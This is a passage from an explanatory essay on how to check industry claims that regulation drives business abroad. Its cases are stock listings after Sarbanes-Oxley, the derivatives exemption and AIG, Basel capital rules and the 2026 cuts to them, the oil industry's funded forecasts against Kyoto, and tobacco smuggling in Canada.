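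The premium for a New York listing did not shrink significantly, at least up to 2005, and a London listing brought no premium in any year since 1990. Doidge and colleagues concluded that New York's advantage was its strict governance, for which London had no substitute. Salmon, in *Good News on New York Competitiveness*, noted that New York was still attracting the same kinds of foreign company as before, while London's main market was doing much worse. London's gains came largely from AIM, its lightly regulated market for small companies, many of which could never have listed in New York.

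Companies that found the law too expensive may have stayed away, which would leave them out of the premium comparison. The accounting researchers Joseph Piotroski and Suraj Srinivasan studied where companies chose to list and found that the law didn't affect the choices of large foreign companies. Small ones became less likely to pick the American exchange Nasdaq and more likely to pick AIM. The warning was therefore partly true, and Congress addressed the problem for small companies in 2010 by exempting the smallest listed ones from the auditor's check.

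McKinsey's job forecast is one of the warnings nobody can judge, because the financial crisis of 2008 destroyed far more jobs than the forecast predicted. It's also unclear how much a lost listing matters. *The Political Economy of Global Stock Exchange Competition* (2025) finds that modern exchanges earn very little of their revenue from new listings, and that most companies couldn't get a high-profile foreign listing even if they wanted one. But it argues that governments have come to treat their exchanges as strategic assets, so they may care about losing listings even when little money is involved.

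### The derivatives exemption

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Some derivatives trade on exchanges, and banks arrange others privately with their customers. In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who headed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), asked for comments on whether the private contracts needed more regulation. She had not proposed a rule, but Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and SEC chairman Arthur Levitt publicly objected the same day. They feared that merely asking the question would make people doubt whether existing contracts were legal.

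In November 1999 a working group of the same agencies, with Born's successor representing the CFTC, advised Congress to exempt most private derivatives. It warned that legal uncertainty could drive the trading offshore and damage American leadership. Congress agreed and passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act in December 2000.

The officials were probably right that some trading could leave. Two American banks can sign a contract in London under English law as easily as in New York. But the exemption didn't make New York the leader. According to surveys by the Bank for International Settlements, Britain had over 40% of world trading in private interest-rate derivatives in 2007, and the United States had about a quarter. In 2010 Congress reversed most of the exemption, requiring banks to report their trades and to pass many of them through clearing houses, which stand between the two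 sides and collect deposits from both. The American share was 41% in 2016 and 32% in 2019. Other countries were introducing similar rules by then, and demand for dollar contracts had grown, so regulation may not have attracted any business. But the figures make it hard to believe that regulation would have driven most trading abroad.

The case against the exemption rests largely on one kind of derivative, the credit default swap. The seller of a swap collects a regular fee and promises to cover the buyer's loss if a borrower defaults. This is much like insurance, and insurers must hold reserves against their promises. But no regulator made the American insurer AIG hold reserves against the swaps that a subsidiary sold, largely through its London office. By the end of 2007 the subsidiary had promised to cover almost $80 billion of securities built mostly from mortgages. As these lost value,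 the buyers demanded cash that AIG didn't have, and in September 2008 the US government rescued the company, eventually committing up to $182 billion. The government later recovered its money with a profit, though nobody could be sure of that in 2008.

The United States had already lost AIG's trades to London, but it still had to pay for the rescue because an American parent company had guaranteed the contracts. Officials who warned about trading going offshore had missed the possibility that a bank or insurer could move a trade abroad and leave the risk at home. A factory that moves abroad, by contrast, takes most of its local pollution with it.

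In its 2011 report, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up, called the exemption "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". The commission thought swaps had encouraged lenders to make bad mortgages, because investors thought the swaps insured them against losses. Other derivatives let investors bet on the same mortgages many times, which multiplied the losses. When AIG ran out of cash, nobody knew which banks would fail if it did.

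Only six of the ten commissioners signed that report. Three of the others, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, mainly blamed a worldwide credit bubble and the housing bubbles that came with it. They pointed out that European banks had failed under different laws, so a change in American law was unlikely to be the main cause. The fourth, Peter Wallison, blamed the government's efforts to promote home ownership.

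The three dissenters make the stronger argument about the main cause. A lender who gives a mortgage to someone who can't repay it loses money whether or not anyone has sold a swap on that mortgage. Credit default swaps made up less than a tenth of the private derivatives market. But a rule could have been worth having even though its absence didn't cause the crisis. If a rule had required AIG to hold reserves, the company would have sold fewer swaps and taken longer to run out of cash.

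### Britain's "light touch"

British ministers used the same argument to promote Britain to financial firms. Parliament had told the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated banks and markets, to consider Britain's competitive position. In a speech to City bankers in June 2006, the Chancellor, Gordon Brown, praised the government for building up its "light touch" system instead of following the United States towards Sarbanes-Oxley. Later that year, when Nasdaq was trying to buy the London Stock Exchange, Parliament gave the FSA power to block excessive rules that a foreign owner might bring. McKinsey's report for Bloomberg and Schumer presented British regulation as a threat to New York, so politicians on each side were using the other city as a reason to go easier on their own banks.

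The pitch appeared to work until September 2007, when customers queued outside branches of the mortgage lender Northern Rock to take out their savings. A year later the government had to rescue Royal Bank of Scotland, which was briefly one of the largest banks in the world. It put in £45.5 billion and had lost about £10 billion of that when the Treasury sold its last shares in 2025.

Adair Turner became chairman of the FSA just as the crisis peaked, and the Turner Review of March 2009 is largely a criticism of his own organisation. He found that the FSA had assumed that markets mostly correct themselves and that a bank's managers and directors are better placed than officials to judge its risks. Its supervisors had checked whether banks had proper procedures but seldom asked whether their business made sense. He recommended that supervisors examine and challenge banks' strategies.

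Turner didn't think supervision was the main cause either. He gave more weight to cheap credit from countries with large savings, and to international rules that let banks hold very little capital against their trading. American officials kept teams of examiners inside the largest banks, and several of those banks also needed rescuing. The FSA's 2011 report on RBS put poor decisions by the bank's managers first, but it also listed the FSA's own supervision among the causes and said that political pressure for a light touch had helped shape that supervision.

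#### What it costs to accept an incomplete claim

Supporters of light-touch regulation showed that the third link largely held, since easier rules did attract business, but they assumed the fourth, that keeping the business was good for the country. That is a fair assumption in most industries. In banking, however, the gains go first to the banks, their staff and the tax office, while a crisis also harms people who have never worked in finance.

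Suppose, with made-up figures, that easier rules bring a country an extra £2 billion a year but raise the chance of a banking crisis from 4% a year to 5%. If a crisis costs £300 billion, the extra risk costs an average of £3 billion a year:

(0.05 − 0.04) × £300 billion = £3 billion

The country is £1 billion a year worse off on average. But in 95 years out of 100 there is no crisis, and the policy looks like a success. A minister who looks back after ten good years will probably conclude that the warning about lost business was right.

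If a crisis cost £100 billion, the easier rules would come out ahead, so the calculation doesn't justify making every rule as strict as possible. But it shows that a forecast of lost business can't settle the matter without an estimate of the risk of keeping that business. The working group on derivatives and the British ministers forecast the lost business but largely relied on assumptions about the risk.

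### Common rules for bank capital

Governments had already found a partial answer. A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders instead of depositors and lenders. A bank that has lent $100, of which $8 is capital, can lose up to $8 and still repay what it owes. Shareholders usually want a higher return than lenders, so bankers tend to see capital as expensive, and a bank that needs less of it can offer cheaper loans.

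After Mexico and other Latin American countries stopped paying their debts in 1982, the US Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital. The banks replied that Japanese banks held much less and would take their customers. This was a reasonable complaint about a process rule, and Congress told regulators to raise the requirements and seek an agreement with other countries. In January 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a common standard. Other countries could now expect the two largest financial centres to apply it to foreign banks too. This threat worked rather like the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members.

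In 1988 the Basel Committee, made up of bank regulators from the main rich countries, agreed on the first Basel accord. It required banks to have capital equal to at least 8% of their loans and investments, weighted by risk. Loans to companies had a weight of 100%, so a bank needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent them. Mortgages had a weight of 50%, so it needed $4 for every $100. It needed no capital for bonds issued by rich countries' governments.

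The accord didn't make competition equal. Japan got permission for its banks to count 45% of the paper profits on their shareholdings as capital, which became a problem when Tokyo's stock market crashed in 1990. The committee also has no power over its members, and its standards take effect only when members write them into their own laws.

Common rules can also spread a mistake to many countries. By 2007, banks in many countries held risky mortgage securities, and the rules required very little capital against them because rating agencies had rated them safe. Turner complained about this gap. Governments agreed on a stricter version of the rules, Basel III, in 2010 and finished it in 2017. Basel III set minimum standards, and any country could go further.

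### The argument returns

The Basel rules weaken a bank's complaint about foreign rivals only as long as governments follow them. In late 2026 both Britain and the United States were reducing their requirements for banks.

Britain abolished the FSA after the crisis and left competitiveness out of its successors' duties. Parliament brought competitiveness back in 2023 by giving the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority a secondary objective of helping the British economy to grow and compete internationally, as far as international standards allow. Because the objective is secondary, protecting consumers and keeping banks sound should still come first.

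The government has kept pressing. On 28 October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, wrote to the Bank of England committee that watches over the whole financial system, calling it crucial that the rules be "internationally competitive" and asking for further changes to bank capital (HM Treasury, *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)*, 2026). In the same month regulators proposed to cut the number of finance jobs that need enhanced checks under the Senior Manager and Certification Regime (Bank of England, *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime*, 2026). Britain had created the regime after the crisis so that senior bankers would answer for their decisions.

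On 26 November the committee proposed to lower major banks' requirements for Tier 1 capital, the kind that absorbs losses first, by about half a percentage point of their risk-weighted assets, or £5 for every £1,000. The Bank of England estimates that its wider reforms could release £175 billion of lending capacity, according to Business Quarter's *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (2026). But banks could pay the freed capital to shareholders instead of lending against it, as Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) notes. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published the same day, warned of a growing risk that several weaknesses in the financial system would cause trouble at once.

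Foreign competition is a poor argument for this cut. Much of the cut concerns lending inside Britain, such as home mortgages, which won't move abroad. The committee may be right that lower requirements would help British borrowers, but that claim should be judged by how they would affect lending and the risk of a crisis.

American regulators have retreated further. In 2023 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision, proposed a version of Basel III that would have raised capital requirements for the biggest banks by 19%, according to Banking Dive. The banks campaigned hard against it, arguing partly that it went beyond what other countries required. Barr then reduced the proposed increase to 9%. On 19 March 2026 his successor, Michelle Bowman, replaced both plans with proposals that would lower the requirements, and the board approved them with only Barr voting against.

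Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, put the reduction for the largest banks at 4.8% once changes to the Federal Reserve's stress tests are included. For the roughly eight banks most important to the global financial system, including an earlier change brings it to 6%, or $60 billion. He counted more than 20 places where the proposals are materially weaker than Basel III, including the rules on trading risk. Basel III lets a bank calculate this risk with its own model, but sets a floor based on a standard formula so that a model that understates risk can't reduce the bank's capital too far. The American proposal drops the floor and makes the formula a ceiling. If the formula gives $100, a bank whose model gives $40 needs $40 in capital, and a bank whose model gives $130 needs only $100.

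Bowman (2026), in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, said that excessive requirements "can harm bank competitiveness", but didn't say which competitors she meant. She called the proposals' departures from Basel modest and argued that regulators should ask whether a rule fits the risk rather than whether it matches an international text. She noted that the most significant departure makes American rules stricter, because banks won't be able to use their own models to judge the risk of loans.

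Most of her case concerned rivals at home. Funds and finance companies that don't take deposits face lighter rules than banks, and strict capital requirements can push lending towards them. This is a better argument than the one about foreign rivals, since a borrower can move from a bank to a fund in the same city. But the risk then moves to lenders that regulators watch less closely, and regulators could respond by watching those lenders more closely instead of loosening the rules for banks. Looser rules for the largest banks might also make smaller banks less competitive. In his dissent from the earlier change (Federal Reserve, 2025), Barr relayed a complaint that such rules would help the largest banks expand at the expense of community and regional banks.

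There is little sign that capital rules have held American banks back abroad. Since the crisis, the largest have had to meet requirements above the Basel minimum, yet they have taken business from European investment banks. A large home market and Europe's weak growth probably helped them more than regulation. But a bank that says higher capital requirements will drive customers away should be able to explain why this hasn't happened already.

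Barr objected mainly that the cuts would make American banks and the financial system less resilient. He also feared that other governments would weaken their own rules in response, in a "race to the bottom". In a speech on the Bank for International Settlements' website, he added that American requirements were already near the low end of researchers' estimates of the best level. Before Donald Trump's second term began, GlobalCapital's *Financial regulation at risk of fragmenting as US deviates from Basel* reported European officials' fears that his administration would abandon the existing plans, forcing Europe to decide how to respond. In January 2025 Britain postponed its own version of the last Basel III rules to 2027, saying it wanted to see what the United States would do. The EU has also delayed its rules on trading.

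The Federal Reserve scheduled its vote on the final rules for 10 December 2026, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026). If Britain and the EU match the American cuts, American banks will lose any advantage the cuts gave them over foreign rivals, and banks in all three places will have less capital when the next crisis comes.

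## Checking who paid for the forecast and what the claimant says elsewhere: oil and coal

The checks so far have covered what a rule costs, whom it binds and how easily business can leave. A listener can also check the claimant by finding out who paid for a forecast and whether the people using it tell other audiences the same thing. The answers can't settle whether the claim is true, but they help show which parts of it need a second source.

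The fight over the Kyoto Protocol is a good case because researchers have since recovered much of the paperwork, and one of the forecasters has talked about the work. In December 1997 governments meeting in Kyoto agreed that 39 industrialised countries would together cut their greenhouse gas emissions to 5.2% below the 1990 level by 2008–12. The United States was to cut its emissions by 7%, Japan by 6% and the European Union by 8%. China, India and other developing countries had no limits, because governments had agreed in 1995 that the countries responsible for most past emissions should go first.

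Kyoto worked as a process rule. It limited a country's emissions, so a Chinese steelmaker would escape it even when selling to Americans. The second link in the competitiveness claim, that foreign rivals escape the rule, was therefore plainly true.

### "It's not global and it won't work"

American industry was already campaigning in the months before the treaty was agreed at Kyoto, when a group called the Global Climate Information Project ran television advertisements. The ads survive in the Climate Investigations Center's *Global Climate Information Project ClimateFacts.org 1997 TV Ads*. In one, a man filling his car learns that petrol could go up by 50 cents a gallon while "countries like China, India and Mexico are exempt". In another, a hand cuts up a map of the world until the United States is almost alone, and the narrator says that 132 of 166 countries won't have to cut back. Both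 end with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work."

The credits named carmakers, farmers, small businesses, pensioners, the National Black Chamber of Commerce and a carpenters' union, but not the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main trade association. Viewers could find the API only in the full list of 35 sponsors on the campaign's website. That list also included the National Mining Association and the Global Climate Coalition, an alliance of fossil fuel companies and other businesses formed in 1989. The coalition's chairman, William O'Keefe, was also the API's executive vice president. According to ClimateFiles' *1997 Newspaper Advertisements by ClimateFacts.org, Global Climate Coalition, trade associations and unions*, many of the trade associations that paid for the newspaper versions were also members of the coalition, so the campaign had fewer separate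 sponsors than the list suggested.

On 25 July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. It urged the United States not to sign any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or that didn't also commit developing countries to emissions limits in the same period. The resolution wasn't binding, but a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but never submitted it for approval, and in 2001 President George W. Bush abandoned it, citing the predicted cost.

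Some opponents openly discussed the demand for Chinese limits as a tactic. In August 1997 Marlo Lewis of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote a memo to the treaty's other opponents titled *Seizing the High Ground*. He reasoned that developing countries could not afford the limits, so by insisting on them "we can kill the agreement and put the onus on China, India, or Mexico" (Lewis, 1997). But he advised against this, arguing that anyone who demands that every country cut emissions concedes that emissions are dangerous, and that President Clinton could meet the demand by giving poorer countries more time, as the Montreal Protocol had done for CFCs.

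The Global Climate Coalition had the problem Lewis described. It was telling the public there was no convincing evidence that greenhouse gases would significantly affect the climate. If that was true, there was no environmental reason to want China to burn less coal, and the exemption can't have been the coalition's main objection.

### People who agreed without being paid

Byrd's position was quite different. He told a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, published as *Conditions Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), that he was nearly 80 and didn't need a scientist to tell him the weather had changed. He called his resolution a "treaty enhancer". His charts showed China overtaking the United States in carbon emissions by 2015, and he wanted every country to accept binding commitments suited to its level of industrialisation.

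The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, had reached a similar view in February 1997. It warned that the exemption would give multinationals "a powerful incentive" to export jobs, capital and pollution. This warning is both the third link in the competitiveness claim and a prediction of leakage. Lewis noted that the mineworkers' union and the coal operators had jointly asked for a treaty modelled on the Montreal Protocol. Their request passes, at least on paper, the test of whether a claimant would accept a rule that also binds its rivals.

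All of these people had a stake in the outcome. Byrd represented a coal state, and three unions helped sponsor the advertisements. But nobody had to pay them to worry about miners' jobs, and the AFL-CIO's witness at the hearings took his job forecasts from sources other than the oil industry's consultants. Their agreement is strong evidence that the oil industry did not invent the complaint, but weaker evidence that the complaint was right, since people can sincerely overestimate a threat to their own jobs.

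### Following a forecast from commission to headline

The best-known figures came from Charles River Associates, an economic consulting firm. *Weaponizing economics* (Franta, 2021) traces the firm's work for the American Petroleum Institute (API) starting in 1991. The API hired the economists David Montgomery, Paul Bernstein and Thomas Rutherford for the 1997 forecast.

They estimated that emissions in the rich countries would grow by about 60% by 2030 if governments did nothing. They then used a model of the world economy to calculate what charge on carbon would raise energy prices enough to bring emissions back to the 1990 level, or 10% below it. The charge came to $200–350 per ton of carbon in 2010 and $430–580 in 2030. $200 per ton of carbon is about $55 per ton of carbon dioxide. After inflation, that is somewhat more than the €80 that European permits cost in 2022 and 2023, so the price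 for 2010 was high but not absurd.

The results depended heavily on the cost of clean energy. The model let a carbon-free source take over once fossil fuel became expensive enough, but the economists assumed that this source would always cost six times as much as fossil fuel, or four times in their optimistic version. They also left out any benefit from less warming or cleaner air.

As with the REACH forecasts, leaving out the benefits meant nobody could use the result alone to decide whether to join the treaty, but it did not make the forecast of lost business wrong. The assumed price of clean energy matters more to the competitiveness claim, because cheaper clean energy would reduce the cost that was supposed to drive companies abroad.

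Franta also criticizes the economists for expecting countries to cut emissions mainly by using less energy. That may be a little harsh, because Montgomery told the Senate that his estimates allowed for power companies switching from coal to gas. The advertisements were cruder, claiming that the treaty would force Americans to cut their energy use by over 20% and ignoring the possibility of switching to cleaner fuels.

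The forecast changed on its way to the public:

| Who used it | What they took from it | What they said about its origin |
|---|---|---|
| Montgomery, written statement to the Senate, June 1997 | GDP about 1% lower in 2010 | Named the API among several clients |
| Hagel, speech to the Senate, July 1997 | Growth lower by "one percent a year", rising to three | "a leading economic modeling firm" |
| Mobil, newspaper advertisement, 1997 | GDP $105 billion lower in 2010 and $460 billion lower in 2030 | A study by Charles River Associates |
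| The campaign's website, 1997 | Petrol up by 50 cents a gallon | "an independent economic research company" |

Hagel's wording made the damage sound much worse than Montgomery's did. An economy that grows by 2.5% a year is 28% larger after ten years. If its output in the tenth year is 1% lower than it would have been, it is still about 27% larger than at the start. If it loses a percentage point of growth every year, it is only 16% larger. Hagel may have misread the figure. O'Keefe had made a similar change to an earlier forecast. In 1991 Montgomery estimated that cutting emissions by a fifth would lower national output by 1.7% by 2020. The next year O'Keefe told readers of the New York Times that merely stabilising emissions could lower output by 2% within the decade.

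The job figures varied even more. In 1997 O'Keefe, citing the firm's work, put the loss at 200,000 to 500,000 jobs. The following year Senator Mike Enzi of Wyoming, also citing the firm, put it at 3.1 million.

Montgomery's testimony also contained a smaller error. He said that American emissions were on course to be 20–25% above the 1990 level by 2010, and that returning to the 1990 level would therefore take a cut of 25%. The required cut would be only 17–20%, since emissions would have to fall from 120–125 to 100. The error may have been only in the testimony and not in the model.

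#### Which assumptions mattered

At the same hearing, Robert Repetto of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, offered a better way to judge such forecasts than asking who had paid for them, which was to examine their assumptions. He and a colleague had collected 162 simulations from 16 economic models, including the government's, and found that six assumptions explained about 80% of the differences between the results.

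Under the least favourable assumptions, returning to 1990 emissions and staying there would leave the American economy 2.4% smaller in 2020 than it would otherwise have been, with growth of about 70% instead of 74%. The loss fell to about 1% if companies and households adapted efficiently to higher prices. It halved again if countries could meet part of their targets by paying for cheaper cuts abroad, and came close to zero if clean energy was also available at a competitive price. The remaining three assumptions, about using the revenue to cut other taxes and counting the damage avoided, turned the loss into a gain.

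Repetto's employer wanted action on climate change, and nobody had to accept his favourable assumptions. But his method lets a reader who knows nothing about modelling ask useful questions, such as whether solar power will really cost four times as much as coal in 2030.

### What the payments don't prove

Franta calls the firm's models "biased in favor of continued fossil fuel use". His evidence supports that, and also shows that the API and its allies hid or omitted their role when they quoted the results. It doesn't show that the economists were insincere. Montgomery named the API as a funder in his Senate statement, as did the firm in its reports. Bernstein, whom Franta interviewed in 2017, still thought the cost estimates were sound, but regretted that he had not been able to tell "the whole story", including what would happen if governments did nothing. According to PBS, he later told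 Frontline that he wished he hadn't been part of delaying action.

Bernstein thought the API hired the firm knowing that its model would show a cost, because in the model any limit on emissions restricted an economy that was already working as well as it could. A trade association doesn't need to corrupt an economist if it can choose one whose usual method gives the answer it wants. The economist can be honest throughout, but the public still hears mainly from economists whose methods suit the client.

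Bernstein also pointed out that other modelling groups got similar results. Franta replies that several of them, including one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also took money from fossil fuel companies. But some of the gloomiest predictions came from the government's own Argonne National Laboratory. Its 1997 study predicted that sharply higher fuel prices would cut employment in the American steel industry by 65%. The study leaked months before its release, and the campaign quoted it eagerly.

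The payments also do not show that the forecasts defeated the treaty. Franta, who has worked as an expert for climate lawsuits, believes the forecasts played a key role, and senators did quote them. But the vote was 95–0 and had the unions' support, so it might well have gone the same way without them. Rampell (2022) reports that Hagel later told Frontline he had been misled, but he was talking about what oil companies knew and had not disclosed, not about Charles River Associates' figures.

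### What Exxon's chairman said in Beijing

Comparing what a claimant tells different audiences can reveal things that a forecast's funding doesn't. On 13 October 1997, less than two months before the Kyoto meeting, Exxon's chairman, Lee Raymond, told the World Petroleum Congress in Beijing that the worst environmental problems of developing countries came from poverty, and that solving them would require "increasing, not curtailing, the use of fossil fuels". Meanwhile, a campaign sponsored by the API, which Raymond had chaired in 1996, was telling Americans it was unfair that such countries did not have to cut back.

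Raymond's full speech, *Energy* (1997), makes the conflict between the two statements look smaller in some ways and larger in others. He brought up the exemption himself. He agreed that developing countries needed fossil fuels to grow, but said the exemption would not protect them, because rich countries would grow more slowly and buy fewer of their exports. He also said that companies in industrialised countries would be "seriously handicapped". Although the two statements look like plain hypocrisy when quoted side by side, someone who opposes all limits can hold all of these views at once, believing that nobody should have to cut emissions and that, if some countries must, it is unfair to exempt their competitors.

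The forecasts are harder to reconcile. Montgomery had told the Senate in June that China "would probably gain significantly in its export markets" if only the rich countries had limits. Raymond told an audience in Beijing that developing countries' exports would suffer. The campaign's website, summarising Charles River Associates, said developing countries could see both gains and losses but were expected to lose overall. Raymond may have had that result in mind, but his message still conflicted with what Montgomery had told senators about China.

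The largest conflict is over what should happen next. If China had accepted limits, most of the complaint in the advertisements would no longer have applied, but Raymond did not ask it to. He hoped that the region's governments would "work with us to resist" climate policies that could harm growth. He also cited the Senate's 95–0 vote as recognition that everyone would suffer, without mentioning that the senators had demanded limits for countries such as China.

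Exxon had business reasons to want China to use more oil. It was studying a plan with Saudi Aramco to triple the capacity of a refinery in Fujian province to 240,000 barrels a day, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *OGJ Newsletter* (1997).

Raymond had given a different audience, the API's 1996 annual meeting, a simpler reason for opposing climate treaties. Franta reports that he called them "the greatest long-term threat to our industry". An oil company loses sales when its customers burn less oil, whether or not its foreign rivals are under the same rule. If China had joined the treaty, Exxon would probably have lost more sales. The oil and coal industries borrowed an argument about foreign rivals that really applied to makers of steel, aluminium and cement, who use a lot of energy and sell to customers who can buy abroad.

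This test compares what a company predicts and asks for in each place. Differences in emphasis are normal, since speakers choose points that interest their audience. But a company should explain why it makes opposite predictions, or why it complains at home about a foreign exemption while helping to preserve it abroad.

### What came true

Byrd was right that China's emissions would overtake those of the United States, but it happened in about 2006, nine years earlier than his chart showed. China's carbon dioxide emissions more than tripled between 1997 and 2024. In 2024 they made up roughly a third of the world's total and exceeded those of the United States and the EU combined, so a treaty that never limited them could not have stopped global warming.

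That doesn't mean rich countries were wrong to start without China. Lewis saw this weakness in his own side's argument and asked whether it didn't make sense to begin with the richest nations and build from there. Other countries' climate rules weren't the main cause of China's growth. China was building cities and power stations for its own people, and joining the World Trade Organization in 2001 made exporting easier. The research on Europe's carbon market found that measured leakage has been small.

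The Argonne study predicted that a broad energy tax would close every American aluminium smelter by 2010. Congress passed no such tax and the United States never ratified Kyoto, but most of the smelters closed anyway. The country had more than 20 in the late 1990s and only a handful by 2024, when China made over half of the world's aluminium. The study was right that American smelters were vulnerable to foreign competition. But if the United States had ratified Kyoto, people would surely have blamed the treaty for these closures.

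#### The countries that ratified

Nobody can test Charles River Associates' forecast for the United States, because the country never joined the Kyoto Protocol. For countries that did join, *Kyoto Protocol Countries Achieved Full Compliance with Targets* (2016), from the journal Climate Policy, put the cost at less than 0.1% of GDP for the EU and even less for Japan, a quarter to a tenth of what many experts had expected. All the countries still in the treaty met their targets. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that only nine of the 36 countries that took part fully emitted more than their limit and had to make up the difference with credits from elsewhere.

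Part of this was luck. The recession of 2008–09 reduced emissions. Russia and Ukraine had large surpluses of allowances because their heavy industry had collapsed after 1990, and in some models reviewed in the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), these surpluses roughly equalled the shortfall of Europe, Japan, Canada and others. Credits were also cheaper because the United States, which would have been the biggest buyer, did not take part.

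Some opponents had predicted that the burden would be uneven. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Costs of Kyoto* (1997) includes a forecast that Germany and Britain would meet their targets easily for reasons unrelated to climate policy. Germany was closing old factories in the former East, and Britain was already replacing coal with gas. The same forecast had Canada losing the most, because it exported so much oil and other energy-intensive goods. Canada was far from meeting its target when it announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2011. The low European costs therefore can't show that costs in the United States would have been as low.

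They do make the most alarming forecasts hard to believe. The United States also had less to cut than Montgomery expected. In 2010 its carbon dioxide emissions from energy were about 11% above the 1990 level, not 20–25%, partly because of the recession and partly because gas was replacing coal. The American economy has grown faster than Europe's since 1997, but a cost of less than 0.1% of GDP can explain very little of that.

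### Solar panels, batteries and electric cars

In 2026 China leads the world in these three industries. By 2024 it was making more than 80% of the world's solar panels, over three quarters of its lithium-ion batteries and about 70% of its electric cars. American engineers had built the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and researchers in Texas had helped to invent the type of battery now in many Chinese cars. This history could suggest that the oil industry won its fight against climate rules and so made the United States lose the industries that replaced it. That would be the Porter hypothesis in reverse, with weak rules making companies less competitive.

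Germany is the best test of that idea. It ratified Kyoto, and from 2000 it guaranteed a generous price for solar power, which made it the world's largest market for panels. The German company Q-Cells was briefly the world's biggest maker of solar cells, but it filed for insolvency in 2012 after Chinese factories drove down prices, and much of the rest of the German industry also failed. Japan also ratified the treaty and led the world in solar manufacturing in the early 2000s, then lost its lead to China. Strong climate rules were not enough to keep these factories in either country.

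China had no limit under Kyoto and burns more coal than the rest of the world combined. Its government supported the makers directly. State banks lent cheaply, local governments provided land, and from about 2009 buyers of electric vehicles got subsidies. For several years, a car qualified only if its battery came from a company on an approved list, which left out the big South Korean and Japanese manufacturers. Subsidies aren't the whole explanation, since plenty of subsidised companies failed, and Chinese companies also had a huge home market, nearby suppliers and many domestic competitors.

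Rules did matter, though they often helped another country's industry. Chinese manufacturers learned to cut costs by making solar panels, many of which German subsidies paid for. California required carmakers to sell some zero-emission cars or buy credits from companies that did, and Tesla earned a good deal of money in its early years by selling those credits to its rivals. Stronger federal rules would probably have given American companies more customers and more practice. But after what happened in Germany, it's doubtful that such rules would have kept most of the factories in the United States without the kind of support China gave its own manufacturers.

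The forecasters of 1997 warned of losses in aluminium, steel, cement, paper, chemicals and oil refining, but not in solar panels or batteries. Those two could hardly have become major industries in Charles River Associates' model, because clean energy in it always cost at least four times as much as fossil fuel.

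## Checking whether the claimant can cause the harm it predicts: tobacco

Tobacco companies have said less than other industries about their country losing its lead. They have mostly warned that taxes and packaging laws would bring in smuggled or counterfeit cigarettes, and that tobacco farmers would lose their income. Cigarette taxes and packaging laws are product rules, so they also apply to foreign brands sold legally. The rivals in this version of the claim are smugglers and counterfeiters, who evade those rules.

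A cigarette company can help cause the smuggling it warns about by selling to distributors who supply smugglers. Exxon, by contrast, had no control over whether Chinese steelmakers would win American customers.

### Smuggling in Canada

Canadian governments raised cigarette taxes by about 600% between 1980 and 1993, and smoking fell in every age group, according to *The Impact of Taxation Reduction on Smoking in Youth*. By the late 1980s, manufacturers were exporting cigarettes, free of Canadian tax, to American towns near the border. Smugglers brought them back, often through a First Nations reserve that straddles the border, and sold them for much less than the legal price.

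A manufacturer loses nothing from this. Suppose, with made-up figures, that it gets $10 for a carton that costs $45 in a Canadian shop, mostly because of tax. If it exports the carton, it still gets $10, and smugglers can bring the carton back and sell it for $25. More people will buy at $25 than at $45, so the company sells more cigarettes. It can also argue to the government that cutting the tax would stop the smuggling.

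Few Americans smoked Canadian brands, so the surge in exports looked suspicious even at the time. The federal government taxed exports in 1992 but dropped the tax within months after the manufacturers objected. In February 1994 it cut its own cigarette tax from $10.36 to $5.36 a carton. Five provinces cut theirs too, and cigarette prices there fell by almost half.

The extent of the companies' involvement became clear only a few years later, through whistleblowers and documents released in American lawsuits, according to NSRA (2009), the Non-Smokers' Rights Association, a Canadian campaign group. The companies eventually agreed to pay C$1.7 billion:

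| Company | Year | Criminal fine | Other payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperial Tobacco Canada | 2008 | C$200 million | C$400 million |
| Rothmans, Benson & Hedges | 2008 | C$100 million | C$450 million |
| JTI-Macdonald | 2010 | C$150 million | – |
| Northern Brands | 2010 | C$75 million | – |
| R.J. Reynolds | 2010 | – | C$325 million |

The 2008 sums come from NSRA's *Financial Settlements Schedule* and the 2010 sums from domain-b's *Canadian tobacco firms settle smuggling lawsuit for $550 million* (2010).

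Imperial and Rothmans each pleaded guilty in 2008 to "aiding persons to sell or be in possession of" unstamped Canadian tobacco between 1989 and 1994, according to the Canada Revenue Agency (2008). Neither plea included an admission that the company had wanted to bring the tax down. The deal also released their executives and foreign owners from prosecution, according to ICIJ's *How to get away with smuggling*, so no trial examined who had made the decisions or why. Northern Brands, a company related to R.J. Reynolds, pleaded guilty to conspiracy. JTI-Macdonald signed its civil agreement "without any admission of liability", according to the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive settlement agreements with tobacco companies* (2010).

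One document suggests the simpler motive of winning back sales. In April 1994 Imperial told its parent company, British American Tobacco (BAT), that it had "rebounded by making its major trademarks available in smuggled channels", according to Tobacco Tactics' *Imperial Tobacco Canada*. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, a review of medical evidence, goes further and describes a well-funded effort to force a tax cut. Companies could easily have wanted both the sales and the tax cut.

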